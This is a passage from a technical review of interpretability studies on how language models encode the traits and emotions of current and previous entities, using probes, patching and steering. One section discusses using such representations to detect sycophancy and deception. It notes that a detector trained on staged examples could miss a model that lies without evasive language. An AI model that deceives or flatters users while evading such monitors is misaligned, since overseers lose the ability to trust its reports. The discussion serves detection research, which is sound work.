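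In Qwen3-0.6B, the two-slot probe scores 44.1%, below the 46% it would need to be perfect on both the current and previous characters. If it were at chance on older characters, it would be right on about 97% of the pairs for those two. Qwen3-0.6B therefore holds both traits nearly as well as Qwen3-32B, and most of the difference between the models comes from older characters. Bogdan and Lindsey infer that representation beyond the current character gets stronger with scale. The comparison between the two Qwen models supports this, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has more than twice the parameters of Qwen3-32B and scores 51.0% with four slots, about the same as Qwen3-0.6B.

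Small differences in the table probably don't mean much. A seven-slot probe can match any six-slot probe by leaving one slot unused, yet accuracy on Llama falls from 53.8% with six slots to 51.3% with seven. That drop must come from how the probe was trained or from overfitting.

### How separate the two slots are

To compare the two slots, Bogdan and Lindsey first correlated the weights of the current-entity classifier with those of the prior-entity classifier. If both classifiers read "calm" and the other traits from the same directions, the correlation would be close to 1. It was .11, so a trait's weights in one slot predict almost nothing about its weights in the other.

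This leaves open whether the two slots arrange the traits in the same way. Even if the slots are perpendicular to each other, "patient" and "calm" might be close together in both, and "calm" and "ambitious" far apart in both. To test this, the researchers computed the similarity between the weights for each pair of the 15 traits within each slot, which gives 105 numbers per slot, and correlated the two sets of numbers. A rotation preserves these similarities, so this second-order correlation would be 1 if the prior-entity slot were a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. It was .34, so the arrangements are partly similar, but neither slot is a rotated copy of the other.

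It could still be a linear copy, because the matrices an attention head applies when it moves information can stretch some differences between traits and shrink others. Any such distortion lowers the second-order correlation.

Both numbers describe the probe's weights, which need not point in the direction in which a trait changes the activations. Suppose that "the current person is tall" adds (1, 0) to a vector and "the previous person is tall" adds (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.6. To read the current trait without interference from the previous one, a probe needs weights such as (0.8, −0.6), and to read the previous trait alone it needs weights such as (0, 1). The cosine between these weights is −0.6. Noise shared by several dimensions changes the weights further, because a probe can use some dimensions only to cancel it.

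A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the one along which the classes of activations differ. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 linear probes on two smaller models for a different purpose, to predict whether a vector from the model's written reasoning would produce the right answer if they copied it into a run without reasoning. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the direction along which its two classes differed was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also shifted when they trained five versions of the same probe on different subsets of the questions. The two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the class means.

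If the slot probe's weights behave similarly, we cannot infer from a correlation of .11 how much the two sets of directions overlap in the activations. Unstable weights would also move both correlations towards zero. Bogdan and Lindsey do not report the correlation between a slot's weights before and after retraining, which would give a ceiling for comparison. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the slots are distinct, because they show that a linear classifier can assign both traits to the right characters. It is less certain how close the slots are to perpendicular.

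### Whether the probe could create the pattern

The multi-slot probe is more flexible than a linear probe because its routers depend on the activation. The final logits therefore combine two functions of $h_t$ and are not linear in $h_t$. Sharing classifiers between characters might also impose a common format that the model does not use.

To test whether the routers and shared weights created this pattern, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate linear classifier, without either, for each of the 144 pairs of character and full stop. The results were much the same. Accuracy was high for the current character, raised for the previous one, and rapidly lower for earlier ones, except that the first character stayed readable. The routers and shared weights therefore did not create the pattern. This control is also the evidence for the strict claim that the previous character's trait is linearly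 available.

The independent probes were less accurate overall, at 50.3% compared with 56.3% for the four-slot probe. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data, because an independent probe gets one example from each prompt, whereas the prior-entity classifier can learn from 28. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by giving the independent probes more prompts. The extra flexibility of the routers could account for some of the gap.

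The independent probes did poorly on most older characters, even though each could learn its own directions. This also counts against another possible explanation, that the model represents older characters just as well but in more formats than four slots can capture.

These accuracies are less useful for showing that the slots are relative, because separate classifiers might use different directions for each character and still produce the same accuracies. A direct test would be to train a classifier to read the second character's trait on the third's full stops, then apply it unchanged to the fifth character's trait on the sixth's full stops. The multi-slot results come close to this, because with two slots one classifier had to work for nearly all the previous characters.

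### Labels and repeated descriptions

Bogdan and Lindsey report no control with altered labels. The most common one trains the same probe on shuffled labels. If the traits were random, as the one-slot result suggests, that probe would very likely score no better than chance on held-out data, so the missing control is not a serious gap.

A more specific problem is that splitting the data by prompt separates the lists but still allows the same description to appear in both training and test prompts. The researchers mention a shared pool of description texts in their account of a related experiment. If the main lists also drew on a pool that was small compared with the 80,000 places to fill, many descriptions in the test prompts would have appeared in training too. The probe could then learn to recognise the text about raindrops and smooth stones and associate it with "calm", without reading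 anything that other calm characters share.

Shuffled labels would not reveal this, because a description would get a different label each time it appeared. A control would have to give each description one random label and use it every time. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran this kind of control for a different shortcut. They gave every place in the model's written reasoning a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by working out where a vector comes from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these control probes averaged 0.62 and 0.60 in the two models, while the real probes averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Recognizing where a vector came from therefore helped somewhat, but far too little to explain the real scores. For the character lists, an even simpler test would be to leave some descriptions out of training.

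If the probe were recognising individual descriptions, the main result would still hold, because the probe would need information about George at the next character's full stop to recognise his description from there. But the claim that the slots encode traits as such would be weaker. The second-order correlation would also be harder to interpret, since similarities between traits would partly reflect similarities between individual texts.

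### The choice of full stops

Bogdan and Lindsey chose full stops partly for consistency, since every description has four of them, and partly because full stops held information about current and past traits more robustly than random tokens did in preliminary analyses. The accuracies therefore describe only full stops, and typical words in the same descriptions probably hold less of this information.

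A plausible reason for the difference is that, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the full stop is the first position where a model that only attends backwards has access to the whole sentence. This makes it a natural place to gather information about the sentence. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that punctuation and other seemingly minor words carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them made models perform worse on two benchmarks.

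Earlier intervention experiments indicate that models can rely on such summaries. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of patching the values at full stops with that of patching the phrases before them. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when no irrelevant text followed the phrase that expressed a preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed it.

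But full stops matter more in some models than in others. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic puzzles and then set selected activations to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24 layers, and none of Gemma's layers. When they replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another puzzle, the answers of GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model sometimes followed the new puzzle, but Gemma's answers hardly changed. They did not test Qwen3 or Llama, so the slot results at full stops may not hold as strongly at other positions or in other model families.

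### One layer and one kind of text

All the Qwen3-32B results come from layer 45, about 70% of the way through the model, and Bogdan and Lindsey report no sweep over layers. A nearby layer would probably have given similar results. When Mehrafarin and Konstas compared three late layers, each two apart, their probes' average scores differed by at most 0.02. A full sweep would still be useful because it would show at which layer Alice's trait first appears on Bob's tokens, and only later layers could use it there.

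The texts are also unusually regular. Each character has one trait and appears only in one uninterrupted description, and all descriptions have the same number of sentences. In a story that alternates between Alice and Bob, it is unclear who the "prior entity" would be once Alice reappears. Bogdan and Lindsey also found the two slots in dialogues where a user and the model take turns describing characters, but these descriptions have the same regular form.

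Every new character starts a new passage, so the probe results can't show whether the prior-entity slot depends on entities at all. The model could instead be keeping a summary of the previous passage, whatever it was about. Testing two consecutive passages about the same person would separate these explanations. If the slot belongs to the previous entity, the first passage's trait should not move into it until a passage about someone else begins.

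*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides some support from different texts, positions and models. Its texts gave each of two objects one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mentioned one object again. At this last mention, linear probes read the other object's colours almost as accurately as the mentioned object's. The difference in accuracy was 7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 9 in Pythia-2.8b, and it shrank to about zero when around 16 filler sentences came before the last mention. In a related experiment with one object, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 25% to 27%, where chance was 25%.

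These results suggest that another entity's properties can also be present on an ordinary noun, in a text that is not a list of people. They are weaker evidence than the character lists in one respect, because each text used all four possible colours. A probe that had identified one object's two colours would have only two left to choose from for the other. Steele and colleagues also conclude that the model re-reads the colours from their source when it needs them, rather than keeping them in a persistent store.

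### What the probes cannot show about use

These results don't show whether the model uses the prior-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey ask whether it is an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effect on the output. It could arise, for example, if an attention head gathers context at each full stop for some other purpose and that context happens to include Alice's trait.

Higher probe accuracy would not help decide this, and low accuracy does not mean the model has lost the information. The third character's trait is hard for a probe to read from the eighth character's full stops, but the model can still answer a question about the third character by attending to that character's own tokens.

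## Evidence from dialogue and other cases of several items at one position

Character lists are an unusual kind of text, and the two slots could depend on that format. Dialogue is a useful second test because the speaker changes from one passage to the next. Experiments on Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that one position in dialogue can also hold information about two people in largely separate directions. Other studies found several upcoming words, or several tasks, in one vector, but these results provide less evidence about entities.

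How much less depends on what the vector holds. A vector that contains "tall" and "cool" holds two features. If it also marks "tall" as the previous person's trait and "cool" as the current person's, it holds traits of two entities. It holds two bindings only if it ties "tall" to Alice and "cool" to Bob, so that the model could recover Alice's name from "tall" using this vector alone.

### Characters from two speakers

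Bogdan and Lindsey made the character lists into a game in which a user and an assistant take turns describing eight characters. The user starts, and so describes the first, third, fifth and seventh characters. The researchers assembled both sides from ready-made descriptions, so Qwen3-32B did not write the assistant's turns. They then trained a multi-slot probe with five slots on the vectors at the full stops.

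The current-entity and prior-entity slots reappeared. Average accuracy was almost the same as for the lists: 46.9% versus 47.0% with two slots, and 56.4% versus 56.3% with four. In this game the previous character always comes from the other speaker, so the prior-entity slot also works across a change of speaker.

Another slot encoded the trait of an earlier character described by the same speaker. It encoded the second character's trait on the fourth and sixth characters, all three described by the assistant, and the third character's trait on the fifth and seventh, all three described by the user. No slot was reserved for the user or the assistant throughout.

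However, the speakers alternate strictly, so characters from the same speaker are always an even number of places apart, and a slot for "two or four characters ago" would produce the same pattern. The extra slots showed no clear division in the original lists, which had the same distances but only one speaker. This suggests that the roles do matter. A dialogue in which the user describes two characters in a row would be a better test, but Bogdan and Lindsey mention that the clean slot structure breaks down when a turn contains several characters.

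They call the extra slots fragile. Qwen3-0.6B had only the current-entity and prior-entity slots, and the Qwen and Llama models organised their other dialogue slots differently. The extra slots also add little accuracy. In Qwen3-32B, a fourth slot added 2.5 percentage points and a fifth added 0.4.

Characters that the user described stayed readable for longer. The third character persisted further into the dialogue than the second or the fourth, both described by the assistant. A steady trend with position can't explain this, because the third character would then persist longer than one neighbour but not the other. Bogdan and Lindsey call the effect modest and suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may teach the model that replies depend more on the user's last message than the user's messages depend on the replies. Running the same dialogues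 through a model before post-training could test this explanation.

In another version, the assistant described itself in place of the second character and the user described themselves in place of the third, using the same kind of text rewritten in the first person. Neither the accuracies nor the choice of slots changed noticeably, and the researchers say they saw no special treatment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct either. The result applies to invented traits, such as waking at dawn without an alarm, so a model could still have a separate format for what it learned about the assistant in training.

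These dialogues are evidence for two entities at one position but not for two bindings, because the probe's task again doesn't require connecting a trait with a name.

### The present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They began with 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character has the emotion but the text never names it. The researchers averaged the residual stream over these stories, from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average over all emotions:

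$$v(e) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid e] - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mathbb{E}[h \mid e'].$$

They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral texts. The resulting vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at the current token, regardless of which character it belongs to.

To separate two people's emotions, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker a random emotion, for example an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They took activations from each speaker's turns separately and grouped them once by the human's emotion and once by the assistant's, which gave four sets of vectors.

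| Tokens | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

The random pairing serves the same purpose as the independent traits in the character lists. Without it, the vector for an angry human on the assistant's turns might mainly represent an apologetic assistant.

The vector for the human's anger on the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the other speaker's anger were also very similar to each other, while the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The model therefore reuses the same directions when the roles switch, as it does with the current-entity and prior-entity slots. If it had one format for the human and another for the assistant, the vectors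 for the human's anger would be similar on both speakers' turns. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave nearly the same vectors.

Vectors for different emotions can overlap more, so the present-speaker and other-speaker sets are not entirely separate. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other speaker's anger are "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For the other speaker's fear, the closest is "valiant" (0.27), and "afraid" itself is also among the closest (0.21).

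Two emotions that are close together in the present speaker's set of vectors are usually close together in the other speaker's set too. For character traits, the corresponding second-order correlation was only .34. The choice of concepts may explain some of this difference. Bogdan and Lindsey picked 15 traits with distinct meanings, whereas the 171 emotions include many near-synonyms and divide broadly into pleasant and unpleasant ones. This gives two sets of emotion vectors more structure to share.

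The overlap between the other speaker's anger and "sorry" led Sofroniew and colleagues to suspect that other-speaker vectors also encode, or at least influence, the present speaker's reaction. To test this, they steered Claude's reply to "Hi, Claude." with vectors from the assistant's turns. The vector for the assistant's own fear produced a frightened plea for help. The vector for the human's fear produced reassurance that the human was safe, and the vector for the human's anger produced an apology that began "I understand you're upset about the situation".

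So the two directions have different effects, and at least some replies attribute the emotion to the right person. But the test was small, with one greeting and, for each of 12 emotions, one published reply per vector. Some replies made little sense. For example, with the vector for a surprised human, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. The researchers picked six of the emotions for closer analysis because those emotions had clear effects.

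The test also doesn't show that Claude relies on the other-speaker direction in ordinary conversation. Showing this would require removing the direction while a user really is angry and checking whether the apology disappears. The study's larger causal experiments used the story vectors, which are closer to the present speaker's vectors. In one, adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of an activity made Claude more likely to prefer that activity.

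A reaction could also get into the vectors in another way. If the model had to write a playful assistant facing an angry human but made the assistant slightly apologetic, the vector for the human's anger would contain some of the assistant's apology, despite the random pairing. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this possibility. It would explain some of the overlap with "sorry", but it is a less natural explanation for a reply that refers to the user as upset.

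In another of their experiments, which used 16 texts about two people with different emotions, the story vector for a person's emotion became active in later layers when the text mentioned that person again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The other person's emotion may still be present, because the story vectors are poor at detecting emotions represented in the other-speaker directions.

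The emotion results are consistent with two entities at one position, which the model distinguishes by who is speaking. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for the traits, because it rests on angles between vectors and a few steered replies. Two vectors can be orthogonal even if no single token contains both. It is also unclear whether the model forms two bindings. In a dialogue between two people, "the other speaker" always means the same person, so the model doesn't need a name to identify them. Dialogues with a third speaker would show whether the model distinguishes between the two people who aren't speaking.

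The two studies both found directions that depend on the current speaker or passage rather than on a fixed person. This agreement is informative because they used different models, properties and methods, although they are not fully independent, since Lindsey worked on both and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote texts for both.

### Upcoming words and unspoken phrases

An earlier paper, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), tested whether several upcoming tokens could be predicted from the vector at a single position in GPT-J-6B. At some layers, its predictions matched the model's own predictions of later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. After "Statue", for example, the vector might encode both "of" and "Liberty". These are parts of one phrase, so the result doesn't bear on whether a vector can hold two entities.

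Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, read out whole phrases that the model hasn't written. If a prompt asks for the boundary around an object that traps light, the model should represent "black hole" internally before it answers "event horizon". Older readouts score one token at a time and may show only "black". The new method uses these single-token results to propose full phrases, derives a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the one being read. Across five models and 2,400 prompts, the intended phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of prompts, depending on which older readout was used. Swapping one phrase's vector for another's shifted the answers in the predicted direction. Each of these vectors still represents a single concept, even though its name takes several tokens.

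One step of the method is closer to the slot result. To derive a phrase's vector, Gong and colleagues ask the model to remember the phrase and then show it an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris". They take a weighted average of the activations on that sentence and subtract whatever doesn't depend on the phrase. In a test with 500 words, this vector was closest to the correct word's reference direction at least 98% of the time in every model. The tokens about Paris therefore carry at least two features, their own content and the earlier word, but the earlier word has no trait that the model would need to bind to it.

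### Several tasks at once

Some prompts call for more than one task at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed worked examples of different tasks. In one set, some examples answered a sum in digits and others in English, French or Spanish words. The final line, "91 + 83", then had four correct answers, and Llama-3 70B gave them probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

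To see how a model does this, the researchers extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B, which are activations that encode the task the examples demonstrate. The vectors from mixed prompts lay between those for the single tasks, roughly in proportion to the mixture. They then patched a weighted average of two task vectors into a prompt with a new question:

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda) V_2 .$$

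The model gave probability to the correct answers for both tasks. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than after real mixed examples, and the balance between the two tasks followed $\lambda$ less closely. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to produce the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

A vector like this holds two features. Averaging works here because both tasks apply to the same question, so the model doesn't have to match tasks to inputs. If it had to give the capital of one country and the continent of another, an average of the two tasks would not specify which task applies to which country. The additive binding scheme has the same problem with two people.

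### Features with the wrong label

If one position holds traits of two people, researchers can misread its vector by looking only at the surrounding text. This is a risk with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. A common automatic method labels each feature by finding what the passages where it is most active have in common. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that this works for features about the current entity but may mislabel features about the previous one.

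Suppose a feature is active whenever the previous character was timid. The labelling program then receives passages about the next character. If stories often contrast a timid character with a brave one, most of these passages will be about brave characters, and the program may call the feature "bravery", which is the opposite trait and belongs to the wrong character. Without such a pattern in the stories, the passages may seem to have nothing in common.

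A similar mistake could happen with emotions. The direction for an angry user is close to those for "sorry" and "guilty", so it may well be most active where the assistant apologises. Someone who labelled the direction from those sentences alone would describe the assistant's emotion instead of the user's.

Including the preceding passage would make such errors less likely. A stricter check is to keep a passage fixed and change only the one before it. A feature for the current character's bravery should hardly change, while a feature for the previous character's timidity should stop activating. Bogdan and Lindsey raise the problem but do not measure how common it is.

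### A proposal for detecting sycophancy and deception

Bogdan and Lindsey also propose that slots could help detect deception and sycophancy, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear. Such behaviour may require a model to represent the facts, the user's opinion and the opinion the reply is meant to leave the user with, all at the same time. If the user's opinion is represented on the assistant's tokens while the assistant claims to reason independently, this might be a sign of covert sycophancy, provided the opinion affects the reply. They did not test this. Their experiments were about character traits, not beliefs, and no assistant in them flattered or deceived anyone.

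The condition that the opinion affects the reply is essential. In these dialogues, a probe on the assistant's turn could routinely read traits from the user's preceding turn. If the same is true of opinions, a detector that only looks for the user's opinion would flag almost every conversation, including those in which the assistant disagrees. The detector would have to measure whether changing the information about the opinion changes the reply.

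Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. But they used the story vectors, so this doesn't show whether a copy of the user's opinion influences the reply.

They also trained a probe to read a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It was 76% accurate on held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, where chance was about 7%. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, which suggests that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

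They had more success with a second set of vectors, taken from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another. The vector for hidden anger was active when people said they weren't angry in situations where they might well be, and steering with these vectors usually made characters deny the emotion. The researchers conclude that the vectors represent deflecting an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself. A deception detector trained on staged examples could likewise learn to recognise evasive language and miss a model that lies without it.

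## Intervention evidence: what the model does with the prior entity

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four intervention experiments to test whether the prior-entity slot affects the model's answers. The model used information about the previous character to work out who came after Alice and whether two neighbours had opposite traits. It apparently didn't use this information to answer whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called.

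Each experiment had 200 trials with Qwen3-32B, the study's default model. The lists are much shorter than those for the probes. In a typical list, Zed is strong, Alice tall, Bob cool, Carol funny, David brave and Elaine organized. Each character's trait is stated in one four-token sentence. The names and traits were picked at random from pools of single-token words. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply so that the next token had to be the answer. They then measured how each intervention changed the logits, and they present the effects in bar charts without giving the numbers.

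### Who came after Alice?

The first prompt contains the list, the question "Who came after Alice?" and the start of a reply, "The character that comes after Alice is". Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that the model answers with a larger version of induction. In induction, which Elhage and colleagues found for single tokens, a copy of the previous token helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

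In entity-level induction, the copy describes the previous character instead:

1. While the model processes Bob's sentence, attention copies "Alice" onto his tokens, in directions that mean "the previous character is Alice".
2. At the end of the prompt, the model forms a query for these directions.
3. The query matches the keys on Bob's tokens, so attention goes there.
4. The values on Bob's tokens carry his own name, and the model outputs "Bob".

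The prior-entity slot tells attention where to look, and the current-entity slot supplies the answer.

To test this, the researchers made a source list in which Alice's and Carol's sentences trade places. Carol now comes before Bob, and Alice comes before David, so the correct answer is "David". Bob's and David's sentences stay the same. The researchers then patched the keys, the values or both from the source list into the original one, on all of Bob's and David's tokens and at every layer. If the proposed mechanism is right, patching the keys should have a different result from patching the values.

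| Patched on Bob's and David's tokens | Where the query finds "previous is Alice" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bob's tokens | Bob |
| Keys only | David's tokens | David |
| Values only | Bob's tokens | Bob |
| Keys and values | David's tokens | David |

Patching these tokens did move the logits from "Bob" towards "David", and keys had a larger effect than values.

The patch's effect must come from something on Bob's and David's tokens that depends on who came before them. A simpler explanation would be that the model finds Alice's place in the list and then uses an order index, like the one Dai and colleagues found, to look for the next place. This can't explain the effect because Bob is third and David fifth in both lists, so the patch would have had no effect on a model that relied only on order.

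Patching Alice's and Carol's own tokens also had a large effect, as Bogdan and Lindsey expected. It is less clear how this patch changes the answer. If the model processed the later sentences after the patch, the copies on Bob's and David's tokens would have changed too. Some of the effect could come from the order index, because this patch does move Alice to a different place.

The probes had read only traits, so this experiment adds evidence that the copy also identifies the previous character, but it doesn't isolate the name. Alice's whole sentence moved, including the copy of "tall", so the model could in principle have gone from "Alice" to "tall" and then found the character who follows the tall one. This indirect route seems unlikely because the model could match the name directly. A source list that swapped only the two names would rule it out.

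### Do any neighbours conflict?

The second prompt asks whether any adjacent characters have opposite traits. It gives examples such as optimistic and pessimistic, explains that rough opposites count, and then presents the list. The researchers added an opposite for each of the 20 original traits, for a total of 40 traits. None of the lists contained a conflict, and none of the examples used a trait from the list.

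The researchers expected that making Alice look uncool on Bob's tokens would lead the model to report a conflict with Bob, who is cool. Patching could not test this properly, because it would also transfer any conflict the model had already computed at "cool".

They therefore steered with averages. They ran the model on 1,000 lists with random traits and saved the vector $h_{p,i}$ at the trait word of character $i$ in list $p$. If $x_{p,i}$ is that character's trait, the prior-entity and current-entity directions for a trait $x$ are

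$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p,i}\left[h_{p,i} \mid x_{p,i-1} = x\right], \qquad v^{\text{curr}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p,i}\left[h_{p,i} \mid x_{p,i} = x\right].$$

The average for "the previous character is uncool" includes very few conflicting cases. If all 40 traits are equally likely, only about one in 40 of the characters who follow an uncool one is cool.

At Bob's trait word, the researchers added

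$$\Delta^{\text{prior}} = \lambda\left(v^{\text{prior}}(\bar{x}_2) - v^{\text{prior}}(x_1)\right),$$

where $x_1$ is Alice's trait (tall), $x_2$ is Bob's (cool) and $\bar{x}_2$ is the opposite of Bob's (uncool). This removes "the previous character is tall" and adds "the previous character is uncool". They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 because stronger steering confused the model. When they let it reason freely under stronger steering, it would report, for example, that Bob's trait was "unknown". One tenth is still a substantial change, because they steered at every layer and the effects build up.

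The researchers steered in two places to find out where the model compares the traits. If an MLP layer compares them at Bob's trait word, where both are present, changing the input to the MLP layers there should change the answer. If attention instead brings both traits to the last token separately and the model compares them there, changing the keys and values at the trait word should change the answer. For this second test, they changed the keys and values only after the model had processed the later characters, so any effect had to pass directly to the answer.

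Steering the MLP inputs made the model favour "yes", and steering in the opposite direction made it favour "no". Steering the keys and values did not produce a conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that MLP layers combine the two slots at Bob's position and compute whether the traits conflict. The model then presumably passes on this result instead of the two traits.

In the current-entity version of the experiment, the researchers steered at Alice's own trait word with $\lambda(v^{\text{curr}}(\bar{x}_2) - v^{\text{curr}}(x_1))$. Both this vector and its opposite made the model more likely to answer "yes", although only the direction that makes Alice look uncool should create a conflict with Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey suspect that both directions damage the model in a similar way and that the damage happens to favour "yes".

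The drop in "yes" answers is therefore stronger evidence about the prior entity than the rise. Damage that favours "yes" could explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain why the opposite vector lowered "yes". To limit the problem, the main comparison subtracts the effect of one direction from that of the other, which removes any effect they share.

The paper doesn't explain why making Alice uncool on her own token failed to create a conflict. One possible reason is that a vector added only to an MLP layer's input does not itself enter the residual stream, so attention could copy it to Bob's tokens only if the MLP layer wrote it back. The strength of the steering is also uncertain. The paper's text places the vector after the normalisation step that precedes each MLP layer, but the figure caption places it before that step, and the same vector can be a much larger or smaller change depending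 on which is right.

The instructions come before the list, so the model can already look for opposites when it processes Bob's sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether it compares neighbours without being asked.

### Is anyone tall?

In the third experiment, the user says the list describes characters for a short story and asks for a possible plot. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning as a series of checks for different traits, ending with the question of whether anyone on the list is tall. In the source list Alice is tall, so the answer is "Yes". In the target list she has a different trait, such as being funny, and the answer is "No".

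Patching all of Alice's tokens from the source list raised "Yes", as expected. Patching all of Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although his tokens in the source list should encode that the previous character is tall.

No character in the target list is tall, so after the patch to Bob's tokens, the copy there was the only trace of "tall" in the list. If the model had used the copy even partly, the logits should have moved towards "Yes".

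In the printed example of the prompt, the reasoning first checks for a careless character and answers "Yes", although nobody in the list is careless. If this isn't a misprint, it could make the model more likely to answer "Yes" throughout. But that effect would be present with and without the patch, so it is unlikely to explain why one patch worked and the other didn't.

### What is the tall character's name?

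The fourth experiment uses the same request for a plot, but the reasoning ends with "The tall character is named". This question requires the model to use a binding. In the target list, Alice is tall and Carol is funny. In the source list, they have each other's traits, so the answer changes from "Alice" to "Carol". (The figure caption describes swapping the names instead, which also makes Carol the tall one.)

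Patching Alice's and Carol's own tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's and David's tokens from the source list had no effect. Bob's tokens should contain both "the previous character is Alice" and "the previous character is tall", so a model could answer from them alone by finding the position where the previous character is tall and retrieving that previous character's name. If the model did this, patching Bob's and David's tokens should have moved the answer towards "Carol".

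After the patch to Bob's and David's tokens, Alice's own tokens still encoded that she was tall, so the copies had to compete with the originals, unlike in the test for "tall". The researchers measured logits as well as counting changed answers, so even a small contribution from the copies should have shown up.

Interpreting both null results requires assuming that Bob's tokens contain Alice's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey write that their probing results suggest a probe could read it there, but they trained those probes on long descriptions and report no probe on these short lists. The conflict experiment makes it likely that short lists also produce a copy of the trait, because the model responded to prior-entity directions extracted from such lists. However, the prompt in that experiment asked about neighbours in advance, which may have encouraged copying. Training a probe on the same activations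 that the researchers patched would settle whether the copy is there. Even if it is, a null patching result is only limited evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### What the four questions need

The table sets out the route that best fits each result.

| Question | Information needed | Slot used | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Which character Alice precedes, and that character's name | Both | Keys on Bob's tokens match "previous is Alice"; values there supply "Bob" |
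| Do any traits conflict? | The traits of two neighbours | Both | MLP layers at the second character's trait word compare them |
| Is anyone tall? | Whether any one character has the trait | Current only | Attention to Alice's own tokens |
| What is the tall character's name? | The name bound to the trait | Current only | Attention to Alice's own tokens |

Bogdan and Lindsey describe the difference as one between relations and facts about a single character, but the routes suggest a more specific description. For "Who came after Alice?", the previous character's information on Bob's tokens only helps attention find the right position. For conflicts, an MLP layer reads that information at the position where it already is. Neither question requires the model to retrieve it as the content of an answer. To answer with Alice's name from Bob's tokens, the model would have to send the information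 to the last token through the attention values, and the experiments showed no sign of this. This reading also fits the models' trouble with sentences that force two bindings onto one word.

According to a footnote in the paper, steering with prior-entity directions had no effect when the researchers asked models to recite the whole list. The models repeated the original list. The footnote gives no data, number of trials or steering strength, so it is weaker evidence than the four experiments, but it is the closest thing to a direct contrast with the conflict test. Similar steering can make the model report a conflict between Alice and Bob in that test, but the model still says that Alice is tall when it recites the list.

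### The comparison with blindsight

Bogdan and Lindsey compare this contrast to blindsight, while acknowledging the risk of treating the model too much like a person. People with blindsight have damage to the brain's visual system and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when they have to guess where an object in that area is. Similarly, an uncool predecessor affects how the steered model judges conflicts, but the model cannot name this trait when it recites the list.

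The comparison with blindsight is limited because a patient with blindsight lacks a normal view of the object, whereas the model can still attend to Alice's sentence. The steering also introduces false information, since the list describes Alice as tall. The model gives the correct answer from an intact record when it recites "tall". The case would be closer to blindsight if the copy on Bob's tokens were the only record of Alice's trait and the model still couldn't report it. The test for "tall" comes closer to that condition, because only Bob's tokens carried the trait after the patch.

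Blindsight also separates behaviour from verbal report, but the four experiments don't. In all four, the model answers an explicit question in words, and two of the questions, "Who came after Alice?" and the one about the tall character, call for a name. The experiments differ in the role that prior-entity information plays in producing the answer.

### The J-space: which information a model can report

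In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) later tested more broadly how using information differs from reporting it. They looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that these representations make up only a small part of its activations. Other information affects the model's output, although the model cannot put it into words in this way.

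Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

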